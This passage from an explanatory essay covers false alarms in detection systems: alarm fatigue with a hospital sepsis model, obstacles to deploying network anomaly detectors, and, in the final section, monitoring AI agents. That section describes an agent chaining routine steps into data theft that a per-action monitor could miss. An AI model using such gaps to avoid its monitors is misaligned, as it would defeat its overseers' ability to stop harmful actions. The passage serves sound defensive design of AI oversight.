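Other errors may make the model look more accurate than it is. The study identified sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and cultures, so it missed patients whose sepsis nobody treated. An alert may also prompt a doctor to order those tests and drugs, which makes the alert look correct. The proportion of patients with sepsis stayed close to its historical level after the new version was introduced, so this effect was probably small. The study compared two versions of an alert, without a comparison group that had no alert, and wasn't designed to measure whether the alerts reduced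 deaths.

### Alarm fatigue

The last column of the table counts every score above the threshold, and the model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. Performance looks much worse when counted this way than when counted by patient. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested the same version elsewhere and found an AUROC of 0.86 per hospital stay but 0.62 per score. About 14.5% of alerts were correct when counted per stay and 4% when counted per score, and the latter means roughly 24 false alerts for each true one.

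People who get that many false alerts may start to ignore all of them, a problem known as alarm fatigue. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department where the first roll-out of a screening process produced so many false positives that clinicians disengaged. The hospital chose a threshold for the replacement process that was meant to avoid this, and accepted that it would catch 76% of cases instead of the planned 80%.

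A stricter alert threshold catches fewer cases but can lead to more responses. Suppose a low threshold catches 80% of cases, but staff are so tired of false alerts that they act on only half of them all, true or false. Then 40% of cases get a response. If a stricter threshold catches 60% of cases and staff act on 80% of its alerts, 48% of cases get a response. If a quarter of those responses come too late to help, only 36% of cases get a timely one. A detector's AUROC doesn't measure how often staff act on alerts or whether they respond in time.

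Hospitals can also silence repeat alerts about the same patient. Wong, Currey and colleagues estimated that doing so for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones would still be false. To identify the true alerts, they suggest having a nurse check at the bedside or discussing flagged patients in team meetings. For slower decisions, such as putting a patient on a watchlist, the model needs only four to eight alerts to find one case, because sepsis at any later point in the stay counts as a correct prediction.

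COVID-19 tested these systems earlier, with an illness absent from their training data. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the first version of Epic's sepsis model around each health system's first COVID-19 case. Between three weeks before that case and three weeks after, the number of patients fell by 35% as hospitals cancelled planned operations, yet daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363. The study didn't measure whether the extra alerts were correct. Many of the remaining patients were very ill, so a high score may often have been justified, but hospitals had designed their response to alerts for bacterial sepsis.

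The model gave no warning that its patients had changed. The University of Michigan's hospital switched off the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many. Tracking the share of patients with alerts, which rose from 9% to 21% across the 24 hospitals, could have revealed the same problem. A hospital can calculate this share the same day because it doesn't require labels.

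### Why network anomaly detectors stayed in the laboratory

Researchers began working on anomaly detection for computer networks in 1987, but by 2010 few of the systems that did well in research had ended up protecting real networks. Networks seem ideal for the technique, because data about normal traffic are plentiful and attackers keep inventing new methods. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) examined why so few systems were deployed. Lecture slides from UC Riverside list three of their reasons: the input varies enormously, errors have serious consequences, and there is a semantic gap between a detector's results and what they mean to the person running the network.

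Normal network traffic varies because people keep doing new things. A software update, a new backup schedule or a popular video can each produce a pattern the network has never carried before, so unusual traffic is a poor indicator of an attack.

False alarms take up a lot of staff time because a person has to investigate each one. If an intrusion detector raises 500 false alarms a day and each takes ten minutes, they use up 83 hours, the daily work of about ten full-time analysts. Axelsson's base-rate calculation showed that even a very low false-alarm rate can produce that many. The same error rate would be acceptable in a film recommendation system, because a bad suggestion wastes only a few seconds of a viewer's time.

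Those ten minutes are necessary because of the semantic gap. An analyst alerted that a computer has sent an unusual amount of data still doesn't know whether a thief is copying files or an employee is backing up a laptop. A detector that looks for the signature of a known attack can at least identify the attack, which suggests a remedy.

Sommer and Paxson's recommendations, as summarised in Stanford lecture slides, start with narrowing the detector's scope. They prefer classification to a search for outliers, so someone must specify in advance what kind of attack to look for. The impossibility theorems about detection lead to much the same advice. The slides also recommend grouping measurements over suitable periods, processing alerts before an analyst sees them and adding background information to speed up inspection. They also suggest using machine learning only to find which features matter,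 then building an ordinary rule-based detector from those features.

Newer learning methods don't remove these obstacles by themselves. According to the UC Riverside slides, which also cover deep learning and self-supervised learning, the methods researchers propose for security rarely work in practice. This is one line on an undated slide, so it is weak evidence about the products companies use now. But deep networks learn their own features, which may be harder for an analyst to interpret than a count of bytes or failed logins, so they could widen the semantic gap.

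### Monitoring AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software, for instance by running commands and editing files. Monitoring an agent raises the same problem as scoring a patient every 15 minutes, because the number of false alarms depends on whether the monitor scores single actions or whole tasks. A monitor that wrongly flags one normal action in 1,000 will raise at least one false alarm in about 18% of normal tasks with 200 actions.

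Single actions can also be uninformative. Reading a customer file, compressing it and connecting to an outside server may each be routine, but together they could be a theft. A monitor that scores the whole sequence can use that context, and it can raise at most one false alarm per task. But if it waits until the task is over, it can't stop the theft.

One compromise is to let the agent continue with steps that an operator can reverse, but hold back irreversible ones, such as sending data out or deleting a backup, until the monitor has checked everything so far. The operator then needs a fallback that is safe at that point, since abandoning a database update halfway may do more harm than finishing it. If a person makes the decision, they need to see the history as well as the latest command. A reviewer who sees only one command and an "approve" button is in much the same position as the remote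 assistant in Michigan, who had a yes-or-no question to answer.
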